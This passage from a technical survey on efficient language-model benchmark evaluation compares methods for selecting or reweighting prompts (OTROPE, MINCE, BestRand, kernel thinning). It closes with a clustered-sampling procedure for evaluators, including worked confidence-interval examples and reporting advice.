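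Wu's group tested the method on about 2,200 models released after the 2,200 that supplied the historical results. When those results were complete, the method's intervals were as narrow as those from a uniform random sample four to five times as large. They contained the true score close to 95% of the time, with no systematic decline for newer models. In a test on GPQA with no earlier results for that benchmark, the method used text embeddings to transfer information from another benchmark, and the gain was at most 1.32 times.

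These intervals rely on a normal approximation, and coverage fell short by up to one percentage point with the smallest samples. The method also picks different prompts for each model, which makes it harder to compare models prompt by prompt.

### Reusing grades from an older model

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses optimal transport to reduce a different expense, human grading. A developer may have human grades for an old model's responses but none for a new model's. In this method, a language model grades both sets, and its grades for the old responses are compared with the human grades to find its errors. The method weights these errors so that the weighted old responses are as close as possible to the new ones in Wasserstein distance, then adds the weighted average error to the language model's average grade for the new responses.

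Because the weights on the old responses can take any values that add up to 1, the optimal plan moves each new response's weight to the nearest old response, as in the redistribution rule. In practice, the method includes an entropy term that spreads the weight over several neighbours. By the same argument as for prompts, the error on a given set of new responses is at most the Wasserstein distance times the Lipschitz constant of the grader's errors.

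The proof that OTROPE converges to the right answer makes two main assumptions:

- Old responses must cover every region of the embedding space where new ones occur.
- The grader's errors must change smoothly with the embedding.

To prove a rate, Xiang's group also assumes that old responses are not too sparse near any new one. The error then shrinks like N^(−1/2) + n^(−1/d₀) + N^(−1/d) for n old and N new responses, where d is the embedding's dimension and d₀ is an intrinsic dimension, so convergence is again slow in high dimensions. If the grader becomes accurate as the data grow, the estimate converges even with poor weights.

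The tests estimated how often people preferred a model's responses to those of its opponents. The table shows mean absolute errors when a weighted combination of small models did the grading:

| Target | PPI | Density-ratio correction | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human responses | 0.105 | 0.129 | 0.071 |

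In the last setting, the error rose to about 0.26 without either the language model's grades or the correction. This suggests that the grader's errors vary more smoothly than the human grades. OTROPE's results varied more between repetitions than the other methods', with a standard deviation of 0.077 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

PPI did poorly here because people had graded another model's responses rather than a random sample of the new model's. A developer who can have people grade such a random sample gets a valid interval without the smoothness assumption. OTROPE also doesn't reduce the number of model runs, since the new model still has to produce every response.

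### Random subsets of a chosen size

*MINCE* keeps a random subset and uses earlier models only to choose its size. Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) started with the complete results of seven models. For each candidate size, they drew 10,000 random subsets, recorded each subset's largest error across the seven models, and took the 95th percentile of these errors. They stopped enlarging the subset once another step lowered this percentile by less than one percentage point.

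| Benchmark | Prompts kept | 95th percentile of largest error | Mean error on compressed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 250 of 541 | 4.5 points | 3.59 points |
| MMLU | 1,500 of 14,042 | 2.3 points | 0.77 points |
| GSM8K | 400 of 1,319 | 4.1 points | 0.77 points |

The last column covers three models compressed to 4-bit precision, which the simulation did not include. One of them had an error of 8.17 points on IFEval, well above the simulated 4.5. The 95% figure applies to the seven calibration models and is not guaranteed for a new one. The stopping rule also depends on the step size, which was 50 prompts for IFEval and 500 for MMLU, so it does not target a particular accuracy. For MMLU, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±4.3 points for any seven models at once, as long as they are fixed before the draw, and it requires no earlier results.

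Clustering by text embeddings did no better than random selection at the chosen sizes. Das's group found that the prompts barely formed clusters.

In *Random Is Almost Enough*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show that random subsets usually have small errors but occasionally have large ones. Models tend to fail the same prompts, so a subset that is too easy for one model is often too easy for the others, and testing more models does not average this error away. Their method, BestRand, runs five probe models on a random pool four times the size of the final subset. It then draws 128 subsets from the pool and keeps the one that best matches the probes' average scores on the pool.

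With 10% of the prompts, BestRand lowered the mean error from 3.17 to 2.67 points on 44 text benchmarks and from 5.48 to 4.82 on 10 agent benchmarks. It also beat random selection on models newer than the probes, while every method that learned from past results did worse than random. But choosing among 128 draws changes each prompt's probability of selection, so the usual interval for a simple random sample no longer applies exactly.

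### Kernel distances

Some selection methods replace the Wasserstein distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel k(x, y) is a similarity score between two prompts, and for the full suite P and reduced suite Q,

MMD² = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢqⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢqⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ).

Each kernel also defines a norm, which measures how rough a function is. The error in average loss is at most the norm of the loss times the MMD. With a bounded kernel, the MMD of a random subset of size m shrinks like 1/√m in any number of dimensions. Kernel thinning repeatedly splits a set into two halves with nearly the same kernel averages and keeps one of them. For suitable smooth kernels, the MMD of the resulting subset shrinks almost as fast as 1/m.

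The faster rate is possible because the kernel bound covers fewer losses. A Wasserstein bound covers every loss with a given L, including ones with sharp corners, while a common kernel such as the Gaussian gives small norms only to very smooth functions. If a model passes one prompt and fails a near-duplicate, the norm of its loss is very large. This norm is also as hard to know for a new model as L is. Audits and random draws within clusters require no smoothness and cover any loss between 0 and 1, but only for models fixed before the draw.

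### A procedure for evaluators

For most evaluations, drawing two prompts from each of many equal clusters is the best default. Every run contributes directly to the estimate, and weak clusters cost little. Fogliato's group also found that, once the sample was spread over clusters, correcting it with predictions added almost nothing. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the suite, its weights, the grader and the model's settings, and decide how precise the result has to be.
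2. Divide the suite into clusters of equal weight. Start with benchmarks and subjects, then use earlier models' results if she has them, and text embeddings otherwise.
3. Choose a random seed in advance, so that nobody can repeat the draw until the result looks good. Once the developer has finished the model, draw two prompts from each cluster independently.
4. Run every model on the same prompts. To compare two models, calculate the difference in loss on each prompt and use the same formulas on the differences. Shared errors then largely cancel.
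5. Calculate the estimate and its standard error. For pass/fail results, the standard error is the square root of the number of clusters with one pass and one failure, divided by the total number of draws.

Suppose she draws 400 prompts, two from each of 200 clusters. The model fails both prompts in 10 clusters and one prompt in 20. The estimate is 40/400 = 0.10, the standard error is √20/400 = 0.011, and the 95% interval is about ±0.022. A simple random sample of 400 prompts would give ±0.029.

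This formula is unreliable when failures are rare, because the standard error is zero if every pair agrees. If the model passes all 400 prompts, the evaluator can instead report with 95% confidence that the model's risk is below 0.0075, since a model with a higher risk would pass them all less than 5% of the time. If there are only a few failures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid but wide margin of ±0.068.

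If she has to keep a fixed reduced suite, she should add a fresh random audit and first check on earlier models whether the correction saves any runs. Her report should include:

- the estimate, the interval and the method of calculating it
- the total number of runs, including the kept prompts
- the clustering method, and the dates of the draw and of the finished model
- for a fixed subset, the distance D(K) and the share of audit prompts whose results differ from their nearest kept prompt's
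- a statement that the interval concerns the full suite, not real use

She should draw new prompts whenever a developer could have seen the old ones, and after using the results to choose between checkpoints, because that choice favours checkpoints that happened to do well on those prompts. If she suspects that a model was trained on an old draw, she can run it on a new one and compare the two risk estimates. With 400 prompts in each draw and a risk near 0.10, a gap of more than about 0.04 would be unlikely by chance. If the developer may have trained on the whole suite, she needs prompts from outside it.
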